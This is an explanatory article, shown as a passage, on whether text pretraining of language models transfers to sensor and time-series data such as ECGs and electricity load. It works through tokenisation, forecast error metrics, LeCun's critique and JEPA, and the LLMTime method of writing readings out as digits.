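# Does language-model pretraining transfer to sensor data and other measurement streams?

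## Measurement streams, pretraining and what counts as transfer

Language-model pretraining trains a neural network on large amounts of text, usually by having it predict the next word or piece of a word, before anyone uses it for a particular task. A measurement stream is a time series, a sequence of numerical readings that one or more instruments take over time, such as the voltage on a patient's skin, the vibration of a pump or the load on an electricity grid. Researchers disagree about whether anything a model gains from text carries over to such streams. Some report that language-trained models learn to forecast faster than untrained ones, while critics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, regard text as a poor foundation for this kind of work. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "transfer" to mean at least three different things.

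### A heart recording as an example

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) published 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. Each recording has twelve channels, which cardiologists call leads. A channel is one of several quantities that instruments record together. The devices took 400 readings a second on each lead. The published data are resampled to 500 a second, so the 5,000 readings per lead contain no more information than the original 4,000. Values are stored in microvolts, so 850 means 0.85 millivolts.

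At the full rate of 500 readings a second, a ten-second recording is a table of 12 by 5,000 numbers. One of the classifiers in *Multi-Label 12-Lead ECG Classification on the PTB-XL Dataset* (2026) takes this table as input. Many of its 60,000 readings are redundant. Lead III is by definition lead II minus lead I, and three more leads are also arithmetic combinations of leads I and II. Neighbouring readings are partly redundant too, because most of an ECG lies between 0.1 and 35 Hz, according to *Automatic Detection for Multi-Labeled Cardiac Arrhythmia*, and 500 readings a second can represent frequencies up to 250 Hz.

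Measurement streams are also noisy. A technical expert went through all of PTB-XL and marked static noise, such as electric hum, in 14.94% of the records, a drifting or jumping baseline in 7.36%, bursts of noise in 2.81% and electrode faults in 0.14%. About 77% had no such mark. Data from wearable devices are worse. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* that readings shift with the placement of the device, the wearer's body and the hardware, that sampling is irregular, and that whole channels drop out. Text has no close equivalent, because a word is the same whoever typed it.

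Analysts use measurement streams for several tasks, and Pagliaro and Anzalone (2026), in *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning*, name forecasting as often the main one. A forecaster uses a stretch of past readings (the context) to estimate the readings over a coming stretch (the horizon), as grid operators do with electricity load. Classification assigns labels to a whole recording. In the ECG dataset PTB-XL, the labels are 71 standard statements about diagnosis, waveform and rhythm, and one ECG can have several. Anomaly detection looks for unusual stretches, such as a sudden burst in a machine's sensor readings. Language models have added question answering, in which a user asks a question in ordinary words, such as whether the heart rhythm is regular, and expects an answer in words.

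### How pretraining works

Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units of a model's input and output. For text, these are words or pieces of words. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors enter a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its layers alternate between two operations. Attention scores how relevant the other tokens are to a given token and mixes in their vectors according to those scores. For example, the word "river" can help determine which kind of "bank" a sentence means (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

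Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next, $x_i$, and adjusts the weights, the network's learned numbers, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A position contributes 1.39 to the loss if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if the probability is 0.5. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes language modelling as a long series of classification problems over a finite vocabulary. The text itself provides the right answers, so nobody has to label the data, which makes training at enormous scale possible. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model pretrained on a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. Building the base model took over 90% of the project's computing budget.

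People then adapt the pretrained model to new tasks. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, distinguish prompting, which describes the task in the input and leaves the weights unchanged, from fine-tuning, which continues training on data from the new task. Fine-tuning can update only some of the weights, and those left unchanged are called frozen. Many experiments freeze the backbone, the main stack of layers, and train only the input and output layers around it. Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task or dataset without training on it.

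LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$. Their product is added to $W$, so the layer computes $h = Wx + BAx$. This reduces the number of trainable parameters from $d \times k$ to $r(d+k)$ (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*). For a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with $r = 8$, that is 16,384 parameters instead of 1,048,576.

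The backbone accepts any sequence of vectors of the right length, whether or not they come from words, so researchers can try it on heartbeat data.

### Turning readings into tokens

Binning divides the range of values into intervals, so that each reading becomes one of a finite set of tokens. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean of the context from each reading, divide by its standard deviation, and cut the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 equal bins. Suppose an ECG lead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 200 microvolts. A reading of 350 microvolts becomes 1.75 and falls into bin 691, counting from zero. Each bin is about 2 microvolts wide, so rounding to a bin loses very little information. The limits of the range lose more, because a spike of 1,500 microvolts rescales to 7.5 and falls into the same top bin as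 every other reading above 1,000. Laglil and colleagues see a related weakness in series with strong trends, which can rise beyond a fixed range.

The bins still need vectors, so Roger and colleagues assign them to the first entries in the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. Bin 691, for example, begins with a vector that pretraining had fitted to some unrelated piece of text. They also use a loss that takes the order of the bins into account. Chronos, an early forecasting model of this type, instead used the same classification loss as a language model, which depends only on the probability of the correct bin. That loss is the same whether the remaining probability is one bin away or 500 bins away.

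Patching feeds readings to the model without converting them to vocabulary tokens. A small trained layer turns each patch, a short run of consecutive readings, into one input vector. In *$t_0$*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) build a family of forecasting models that use patches of 32 readings. They call the patch the closest analogue of a language token, except that tokens are discrete and readings are continuous. At 500 readings a second, a patch covers 64 milliseconds, a little less than the main spike of a heartbeat usually lasts. One lead of a ten-second ECG makes 157 patches, the last of them padded, and twelve leads make 1,884, compared with 60,000 tokens under binning. Because attention compares positions in pairs, a single sequence holding the whole recording needs roughly a thousandth as many comparisons. The drawback is that the input and output layers are new and have to learn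 from measurement data.

### Three things people mean by transfer

In machine learning, "transfer" usually refers to weights. A developer takes a language model's trained weights and continues training on time series, hoping that the new model learns faster or ends up better than it otherwise would. Beating rival forecasters does not show that the pretrained weights helped, because the advantage could come from the transformer architecture, patching, the number of weights or the fine-tuning data. The control for these other causes is random initialisation, which means starting the same architecture from untrained weights. If both copies use the same data, tokens and number of training steps, only the pretraining differs.

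Even then the design needs care. Roger and colleagues found that language-trained weights moved ahead early, but that by step 4,096 both starts had reached similar error. That is a head start. It is worth having when data or computing time is short, though it does not make the final forecaster any better. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025), by contrast, reports that a pretrained model stayed ahead of its random twin consistently, so the length of training and the choice of model have to be part of any claim. One way to put a number on a head start is effective data transfer,

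$$D_T(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_R^{-1}(\ell) - \mathcal{L}_P^{-1}(\ell),$$

the extra training data that the random start needs to reach the same loss $\ell$ as the pretrained one. Freezing complicates matters. A frozen random backbone is a weak opponent, because training can never repair its layers, so a frozen language backbone should also face a random one that is free to train throughout.

Other claims are about direct use, where the finished model takes in the signal and produces the forecast or diagnosis itself. The signal may arrive as written digits, as a plot, or through a sensor encoder, an added network that turns readings into vectors for the language model. Good evidence for these claims is accuracy on recordings that were not in the training data, compared with both a simple baseline and a specialist model. For question answering, it should also include a run with the signal blanked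 out or swapped for another patient's. If accuracy barely drops, the model was getting the answers from the wording of the questions. If developers trained an encoder, they also need an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component, to find out whether the language model contributed anything.

A model can forecast badly when used directly and still provide useful starting weights for fine-tuning. When Roger and colleagues gave Qwen3 the numbers as text, with no fine-tuning, its error on one-step forecasts (measured by CRPS, explained below) was 213.5, against 11.94 for ARIMA, a decades-old statistical method that extrapolates from recent values and recent errors. Yet this same model's weights gave fine-tuning a head start.

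Tool use is a different case because the language model writes and runs code, and the readings may never enter the model. Given an ECG file, it might call BioSPPy, a software package that Wagner and colleagues mention for locating R-peaks (the tall spike in each heartbeat), then compute the gaps between the peaks and report an irregular rhythm. Pretraining contributes knowledge of programming and signal processing, much of which people had already written down as text. A randomly initialised model is not a useful control because it can't write working code. A sensible comparison is a fixed script that uses the same software without a language model, on tasks with verified answers. A model could succeed at these tasks whether or not text pretraining prepares its layers to process raw voltages.

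### Measuring the error of a forecast

Classifiers and forecasters need different scores. For ECG labels Wagner and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen record with a given label scores higher than one without it. For forecasts, let $y_t$ be the actual reading, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $H$ the number of steps in the horizon. Mean squared error and mean absolute error are

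$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|.$$

Both depend on the units, so nobody can average them sensibly over microvolts and megawatts. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed a remedy in 2006, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*: the mean absolute scaled error,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|},$$

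where the sum runs over the $T$ past readings. The denominator is the average past error of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season ($m$ steps) earlier. For hourly load with a daily cycle, $m$ is 24. With $m = 1$ the naive forecast just repeats the last reading.

Suppose the load on a small grid over five hours was 50, 54, 52, 56 and 54 megawatts. The absolute hourly changes are 4, 2, 4 and 2, so with $m = 1$ the MASE denominator is their average, 3. A model forecasts 56 and 56 for the next two hours, and the actual loads are 58 and 55. The errors are 2 and −1, which gives an MAE of 1.5, an MSE of 2.5 and a MASE of 0.5. The MAE is therefore half the average error from repeating the previous hour's value over the first five hours. If the errors had been 3 and 0, the MAE would be the same but the MSE would rise to 4.5, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

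Many users also need to know how uncertain a forecast is. A forecast of the $q$-quantile is a value that the reading should stay below with probability $q$. The quantile loss, or pinball loss, scores it:

$$\rho_q(u) = u\,(q - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}), \qquad u = y - \hat{y}^{q},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{u<0\}$ equals 1 when the reading falls below the forecast and 0 otherwise. At $q = 0.9$ each unit by which the reading exceeds the forecast costs 0.9, and each unit by which it falls short costs 0.1. The continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, extends this to the whole predicted distribution. As *Zeus* (2026) sets out, it is the integral of twice the quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, and in practice researchers average over a few levels. With only three levels, here is the first hour of the grid example, when the load was 58:

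| Forecast | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Quantile losses | Approximate CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate spread | 52, 56, 61 | 0.6, 1.0, 0.3 | 1.27 |
| Single value | 56, 56, 56 | 0.2, 1.0, 1.8 | 2.00 |
| Very wide spread | 40, 56, 72 | 1.8, 1.0, 1.4 | 2.80 |

All three have the same median and an absolute error of 2. The moderate spread scores best, and the very wide one scores worse than no spread.

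Published MASE and CRPS figures are not always on the same scale. GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, divides each model's MASE and CRPS by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task, then takes the geometric mean across tasks. A score of 1 therefore means no better than that baseline. In the comparison by Meyer and colleagues, the best zero-shot model had a CRPS of 0.4557. Roger and colleagues report CRPS in the units of the data, without dividing by a baseline score. Their MASE divides by changes within the forecast window instead of past changes, so neither metric can be ranked against GIFT-Eval scores.

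## The argument that text pretraining is a poor basis for sensor analysis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made the best-known case against using language models on sensor data. He called them "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as those from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). LeCun spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist and left to found AMI Labs (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026), which has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

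LeCun does not number the premises, but the interviews and talks of 2025 and 2026 come to roughly this:

1. Predicting discrete tokens cannot represent the range of things that may happen next in a continuous world with many dimensions.
2. Text holds little of the information in sensory data.
3. Signals differ in structure from language.
4. Automation in industry and science therefore needs models trained on the signals themselves.

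People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from these premises. The strong conclusion is that nothing useful transfers from text. "Completely useless" is the version of it about direct use. The version about starting weights would be that language-trained weights are never better than random ones, and the head start that Roger and colleagues measured is evidence against that. The weak conclusion is that something transfers, but so inefficiently that spending the same money on training with signals would achieve more.

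### Can tokens represent a continuous future?

A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its finite vocabulary. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun argues that this approach fails for video. He says that many details of the next frame are not in the earlier ones, and that a probability distribution over all possible frames is mathematically intractable. The Decoder quotes him describing the future as "basically an infinite list of possibilities".

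For a single channel, continuity is no obstacle. With 1,024 bins over ten standard deviations, a forecaster that reports the middle of the correct bin is off by at most half a bin width,

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{1024}\approx 0.005$$

standard deviations, for any value in range. Bins can also represent uncertainty of almost any shape, including two separate peaks for a valve that will be either open or shut. Besides, the pixels of digital video are already discrete, usually with 256 levels per colour, and video is LeCun's main example of where the method fails.

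The number of joint outcomes is a more serious problem. With $C$ channels and $H$ time steps, there are $1024^{CH}$ combinations of bins. At one instant, two channels have about a million combinations and twelve ECG leads have about $10^{36}$. One second of a twelve-lead ECG, which is 6,000 readings, has about $10^{18{,}062}$. Nearly all of these are physically impossible, because some leads are exact combinations of others and neighbouring readings have similar values, but a model has to learn that.

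Text has the same explosion. A passage of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of $10^{5{,}000}$ possible passages. Language models cope because they never list the passages. They use the chain rule of probability,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and each factor covers only one token. For a second of ECG, this means 6,000 predictions with 1,024 probabilities each. The rule is exact, and it holds for voltages as well as words, so "cannot represent" is too strong.

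The chain rule gives the probability of one particular future, or a way to draw sample futures. To estimate how likely the load on a grid is to exceed a limit at some point tomorrow, an operator could generate a sample of 1,000 days and count those in which it does. That works for common events, but an event with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from about nine in ten such samples.

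Channels recorded together also have no natural order. A model can predict the twelve leads of an ECG one after another, which keeps the rule exact but makes the sequence twelve times as long. Predicting all twelve at once, each with its own distribution, is faster, but if the model samples each lead separately, its values for lead III will not equal lead II minus lead I.

Errors can accumulate when a model's output becomes its next input. In training, the model predicts from real readings, but in use it predicts from its own earlier forecasts. Suppose a temperature is returning to normal, with 98% of its deviation remaining after each step, but the model has learned 99%. After one step, the forecast is off by 1% of the original deviation. After 50 steps, 36.4% of the deviation remains but the model forecasts 60.5%, an error of about 24% of the original deviation. The error later shrinks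 because both values approach normal, but it would keep growing if the process grew instead of settling. ARIMA, which uses no tokens, feeds its forecasts back in the same way. Some time-series foundation models need fewer such steps because they predict quantiles for many future readings at once, though separate quantiles for each reading do not describe how the readings vary together.

LeCun has another objection, about what the training rewards, which I think holds up better. His example in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall, but nobody can predict which way, and a model that has to account for every detail must deal with both. Sensor noise raises the same issue. If the noise on a rescaled reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, even a perfect model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely bins,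 so its average loss is about 3.7 per reading. This minimum is the same for every model, so it does not push training in a wrong direction. But a faint change in the shape of a heartbeat may alter the loss very little, and a model can score well without learning it.

### How much a child sees

LeCun supports the second premise with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun tells Gamble that each fibre of the optic nerve carries about one byte a second and that each eye has about a million fibres, so

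$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2{,}000{,}000\times 1\approx 1.15\times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a summary of a debate in which LeCun took part, estimates that the largest language models are trained on about 30 trillion tokens of text, or roughly $10^{14}$ bytes. By that estimate, a young child has seen about as much data as these models are trained on.

The multiplication is correct, but the rate per fibre is uncertain. An older version of the calculation, which Le (2025) restates in *Model Distillation*, used ten bytes a second per fibre and only about $10^{13}$ bytes of text, and put the child's data at 50 times the text. The Decoder gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second and a total of $10^{14}$ bytes, although that rate gives $10^{15}$. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) does not add up all the senses, but calls a much lower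 figure, 474 kilobits a second, easy to argue for.

| Estimate | Bytes per second | Total over 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, in Le | 20 million | $1.15\times10^{15}$ |
| Recent version, in Gamble | 2 million | $1.15\times10^{14}$ |
| Lower figure, in *On the efficiency of human intelligence* | 59,000 | $3.4\times10^{12}$ |

These totals differ by a factor of more than 300. Even if the middle one is right, it makes the two amounts equal, which is weak evidence that text holds little. LeCun's point is about efficiency. From a similar number of bytes, a child learns that objects fall and continue to exist when out of sight, while no robot can yet clear a dinner table. That is a fair observation, but a child also acts on the world and gets a response, and evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, so it is far from a random initialisation.

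Byte count is a poor measure of useful information. A ten-second ECG takes up 120,000 bytes at two bytes per reading, but many of them are redundant because some leads are calculated from others and the signal has been resampled. Whether the rhythm is regular is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit, and a cardiologist's one-line report may supply it.

LeCun replies, as Le also records, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, because a model can learn to predict one part of a recording from another only if the two parts overlap in content. That is true, but it means that the number of bytes measures how much material a model has to practice on, and text is redundant too.

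A narrower version of the premise seems right to me. Text pretraining can teach a model how bearings fail and how irregular heartbeats show up on an ECG, because people have written a great deal about both. But it gives the model very little practice in finding the tall spike of a heartbeat in a noisy voltage recording.

### Differences in structure

AMI Labs describes real-world data as "continuous, high-dimensional, and noisy", whichever sensor it comes from. Noise is the most obvious difference from text. A typing error changes one word, whereas electrical noise shifts every reading a little.

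A model that receives only the numbers also has no direct way to tell the sampling rate. Forty-eight consecutive readings could cover about a tenth of a second of an ECG or two days of hourly electricity load. The units are missing too, so 850 may mean microvolts or megawatts. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all series on one scale, but it also removes their absolute size. Doctors diagnose some enlarged hearts partly from unusually tall ECG spikes, which can look ordinary after rescaling. Finally, a machine may have hundreds of sensors running in parallel, whereas a text is one sequence.

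These differences don't rule out transfer. Many of them mainly affect the input and output layers, which developers often replace. The layers in between may have learned operations that both kinds of data need, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what followed it. Comparing the pretrained model with a randomly initialized one can test this.

The third premise also poses a problem for LeCun's own plan. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun hopes to pretrain a generic encoder on data from many sources, "as long as the input representation does not vary widely". The input representation of sensor data does vary widely. A model pretrained on heartbeat data and then applied to turbine data has to handle a different sampling rate, scale and number of channels.

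### JEPA and the case for training on signals

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A masked autoencoder, a common rival, hides part of the input and reconstructs the raw values. JEPA predicts a representation of the missing part instead, as *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) explains. Let $x$ be the readings so far and $y$ the later ones. An encoder $f$ turns each into a vector, and a predictor $g$ estimates the second vector from the first. One version of the training loss is

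$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert g(f(x))-f(y)\rVert^2+\lambda R(f).$$

Without the last term, the encoder could ignore its input and always output the same vector, which would make prediction perfect but useless. This failure is called collapse. The term $R$ prevents it by pushing the vectors to spread out in all directions, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight.

In the pen example, the representation can record that the pen will fall and leave out which way it falls. Several groups have adapted the idea to time series. *Joint Embeddings Go Temporal* (2025) cuts a series into patches, hides some and predicts their representations from the others. *CF-JEPA* (2026) predicts forward in time without hiding anything, and lists other variants for detecting anomalies and analysing biological signals.

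JEPA discards what it cannot predict, which is not always what the user wants to discard. Electric hum on an ECG, for example, is highly predictable but carries no information about the heart. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse a related weakness. If both training views come from one observation, such as two crops of one photograph, they share its camera angle and lighting, and the encoder may use part of its vector to represent them. They recommend using two separate observations of the same scene. For an ECG, that might mean recording one patient on two machines, which is much harder than taking two stretches of one recording.

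Feng, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested JEPA pretraining on measurements in *Does Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture Pretraining Help Time Series Forecasting?* They used eleven datasets, mostly electricity-transformer, weather and road-traffic data, and trained nine forecasting architectures both with a JEPA stage and from random weights without one. Both versions then had the same forecasting loss and settings, and the total number of passes through the data matched.

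The effect of JEPA pretraining depended heavily on the architecture. STGCN, which passes information between neighbouring road sensors, improved its mean absolute error on five of six traffic datasets, by up to 8.3%. A transformer called STTN improved by 12.3% on one of them. Autoformer, another transformer, became 15.5% worse on weather data, and ASTGCN became worse on all six traffic datasets. The pretraining used the same pairs of past and future readings as the fine-tuning, so the results do not show what JEPA could gain from a large collection of other recordings. Feng and colleagues also did not compare JEPA with language pretraining.

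AMI Labs lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as applications. LeCun's examples in Gamble include running a jet engine or a chemical process and planning treatment to control a patient's blood sugar. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again argued for world models in industry (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). A world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action.

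This is more than most sensor analysis requires. Reading an ECG or forecasting tomorrow's load doesn't involve choosing an action, but control does, and a model that learns only from past recordings can get the effects of actions wrong. If operators open a valve whenever pressure rises, the logs will show open valves together with high pressure, and a model could wrongly predict that opening the valve raises the pressure. Neither training on signals nor JEPA on its own removes this problem. Engineers also have other ways to build predictive models. In *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s.

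### The replies

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued the other side in Pioneer Works' public debate *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produces complicated results at enormous scale. The Decoder reports two pieces of evidence from Brown's side: language models solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and researchers have found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

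Brown answers the argument about the amount of data by distinguishing learning speed from final ability. TeamDay's summary gives two of Brown's examples: a cat learns to walk in a week while a human takes a year, and chess programs play far more games than any grandmaster but end up stronger. I find this a good answer to the byte comparison. It is less convincing for sensor analysis, because Brown's main evidence comes from mathematics, and LeCun already accepts that language models work well there and in coding, where, he says in Gamble, manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning. LeCun instead proposed a test that he says a language model will never pass, clearing a dinner table and loading a dishwasher, according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*

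*From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) argues that a language model is formally a world model, whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token, and so rejects the choice between the two. It then describes steps from next-token prediction to JEPA. A model can predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, then its own next internal state, and finally the state of an outside world after an action. The first three steps can still use ordinary internet text.

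This works as a definition, but it is not much help in deciding whether text helps with voltages. Dubois's clearest evidence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on the moves of the board game Othello. Its internal activations encode the positions of the pieces with over 99% accuracy, so learning to predict tokens can produce a model of the state underlying them. However, OthelloGPT learned from Othello games, not general text, so it supports next-token prediction on data from the field in question, which for a factory would be its own readings. Othello is also free of noise, unlike sensor readings. Dubois concedes that the last step is hard, because there are around $10^9$ samples of recordings labelled with actions, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text, and nobody knows which architecture suits continuous states best.

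LeCun's own research partly supports the idea of a spectrum. Balestriero and LeCun show that the next-token loss has the form of a JEPA. For a context $c$ with vector $h(c)$ and a next token $y$ with vector $w_y$, it is

$$-\langle h(c),w_y\rangle+\log\sum_v e^{\langle h(c),w_v\rangle}.$$

The first term rewards a match between the context and the next token. The second penalises a high score for any token in the vocabulary, so it serves as the term that prevents collapse. The choice of pairs is different. A passage and its continuation share an author and a style, whereas two captions of one photograph share mainly the scene.

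They then trained text models with JEPA and with next-token prediction on descriptions of web images, and checked how often each picked the same nearest neighbours as DINOv2, a vision model. Next-token prediction needed 900 million samples to reach the agreement that JEPA reached with 21.6 million, about 42 times as many. Both models read only text, though an image-captioning model had written many of the descriptions. So text training can produce structure that matches images, but next-token prediction needs many more samples to do it. For images, that supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one. The experiments covered only text, images and video, so it is unknown whether the factor of 42 applies to vibration or heartbeats.

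Another, more practical reply is that developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and in some cases on audio and video. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun describes how people cut images and video into small squares, turn each square into a vector, as they do with words, and predict the next frames. He says that this does not work very well, because it still involves predicting every detail. His objection is therefore to the method of prediction rather than to training on text. Training on several kinds of data also complicates experiments, because if such a model reads a plotted ECG correctly, its image training may be the reason.

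### What should happen if the argument is right

If the strong claim is right, language-trained weights should never beat random ones on measurement data, even when there is very little of it. If the weak claim is right, they may give an initial advantage, but it should shrink as the amount of measurement data grows, and a model pretrained on signals with the same amount of compute should do better. Developers should be able to replace the language backbone of a forecasting model with a much smaller network trained from scratch and lose little accuracy. Extra text pretraining should do little to improve a model's ability to read raw signals.

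If the first premise is right, language-trained models should fall further behind as the number of channels and the forecast horizon increase. A model that forecasts a single hourly load series well may still do badly on twelve ECG leads at once. If the gap did not widen, the problem of joint outcomes would matter less than LeCun thinks.

If LeCun is right, JEPA should beat methods that predict raw readings, with the largest margin on noisy recordings. I would expect a clearer advantage in classification than in forecasting, where the user wants the raw values. A language model that answers questions about a signal directly should often give the same answer when one patient's recording is replaced with another's. A language model's success at writing code to analyse the recording would not count against LeCun, because he already accepts that language models can program.

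## Writing measurements out as text

The most direct way to give measurements to a language model is to write them in the prompt as digits. The model needs no new layers or extra training, so whatever it does well comes from its existing training and the prompt. This makes the method a fairly clean test of what a text-trained model can do with numbers.

### LLMTime

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMTime, an early method for forecasting from measurements written out as text.

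LLMTime first divides every reading by a constant, chosen so that a set percentile of the past readings becomes 1. If the constant for one ECG lead is 200 microvolts, a reading of 146 microvolts becomes 0.73 and a spike of 500 becomes 2.5. Dividing by the maximum instead would keep every past value at or below 1. The prompt would then contain almost no examples of a number gaining a digit, and the model would be less likely to forecast a value higher than any before.

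Next, LLMTime writes every number to the same number of decimal places and drops the decimal point, which is then redundant. With two decimal places, 0.73 becomes 73 and 2.5 becomes 250.

GPT-3's tokeniser splits numbers into chunks based on how often those chunks occur in text, so 42235630 becomes 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can produce entirely different chunks. LLMTime puts spaces between the digits to give each its own token, and commas between the readings, so the two readings above become "7 3 , 2 5 0". Meta's LLaMA models already treat each digit as a token, and the extra spaces made their forecasts worse.

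The model then continues the string. LLMTime draws about 20 continuations and converts them back to the original units. Their median at each time step is the point forecast, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

The token probabilities also give a probability density, which allows a comparison with statistical methods that produce one directly. Suppose the model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.5, then the digit 3 a probability of 0.25, then the closing comma a probability of 0.8. The product, 0.1, is the probability that the rescaled reading lies between 0.73 and 0.74. LLMTime spreads it evenly over that bin by dividing by the bin's width:

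$$\frac{0.1}{0.01}=10 \text{ per rescaled unit},\qquad \frac{0.1}{2\ \text{microvolts}}=0.05 \text{ per microvolt}.$$

In general, if $z$ is the original reading, $x$ its rescaled value, $p_k$ the probability of its bin and $n$ the number of decimals, then

$$\log p(z)=\log p_k+n\log 10+\log\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|.$$

Without the correction for width, a model that wrote more decimals would score worse merely because its bins were narrower.

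With GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 70B as the language model, LLMTime had the best or second-best mean absolute error on each of three forecasting collections, which contain 29 datasets in all. On one collection, a set of eight series, it also beat ARIMA and several neural networks on CRPS and likelihood, although the networks, unlike the language models, had been trained on those series. Base models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also forecast better. This is consistent with the very poor result that Roger and colleagues got when they entered numbers as text into the small Qwen3-0.6B.

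In these tests, LLMTime was not compared with any large model pretrained on time series. It also forecasts each channel separately, so it cannot use relations between ECG leads. The test series were public, so the pretraining data may have contained the outcomes to be predicted, a problem that Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call parametric leakage in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Gruver and colleagues checked for this with datasets that could not have been in the training data, and LLMTime did well on those too.

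More surprisingly, GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3. GPT-4's tokeniser made it hard to keep digits separate, and OpenAI had trained it on human ratings of its answers, which is known to make a model's stated probabilities less reliable. The chat versions of LLaMA-2 also forecast worse than the versions with only text pretraining, so training a language model to be a good assistant can make it worse at forecasting.

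### The cost of a long recording

Writing numbers as text uses a lot of tokens. A ten-second, twelve-lead ECG with 60,000 readings takes 240,000 tokens if each reading uses three for its digits and one for a comma, not counting minus signs. Splitting the same readings into patches of 32 would produce only about 1,875 vectors. The text version is 128 times as long, so attention requires about $128^2\approx16{,}000$ times as many comparisons.

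Resampling the ECG to 100 readings a second would cut the total to 48,000 tokens and still keep frequencies up to 50 Hz, which covers most of the signal. Dropping a digit from every reading of the full recording would save 60,000 tokens. Gruver and colleagues also had to choose between more precision and a longer history, because some of their series did not fit into the models' context windows.

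Output length is also limited. In a 2026 forecasting test described below, the language models could generate at most 16,000 tokens per answer. At four tokens per reading, that is 4,000 readings, enough for eight seconds of one ECG lead or two-thirds of a second of all twelve.

### Copying patterns from the prompt

A language model that has never trained on signals can still forecast them if it has learned to continue patterns. Gruver and colleagues point to two tendencies of language models. They tend to repeat sequences, which is a nuisance in ordinary writing but useful for seasonal data. After 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, the likely next number is 1.0. They also tend toward simple rules, such as adding 1.4 each time to continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4. Combining a trend with a cycle is harder, and GPT-3 did so only some of the time.

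Researchers have found a mechanism for the copying, a transformer circuit called an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If B followed A earlier in the prompt and A has just appeared again, the circuit predicts B. These circuits form during ordinary training on text.

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, tested how well copying alone can forecast a series. Their algorithm takes the last $D$ readings, finds the most similar earlier stretch of that length, and copies what followed it. For example, with $D=2$ and the series 10, 14, 19, 12, 10, 15, the last two readings are 10 and 15, and the closest earlier pair is 10 and 14. The forecast is the readings that followed that pair (19, 12, 10, 15), repeated for as long as necessary.

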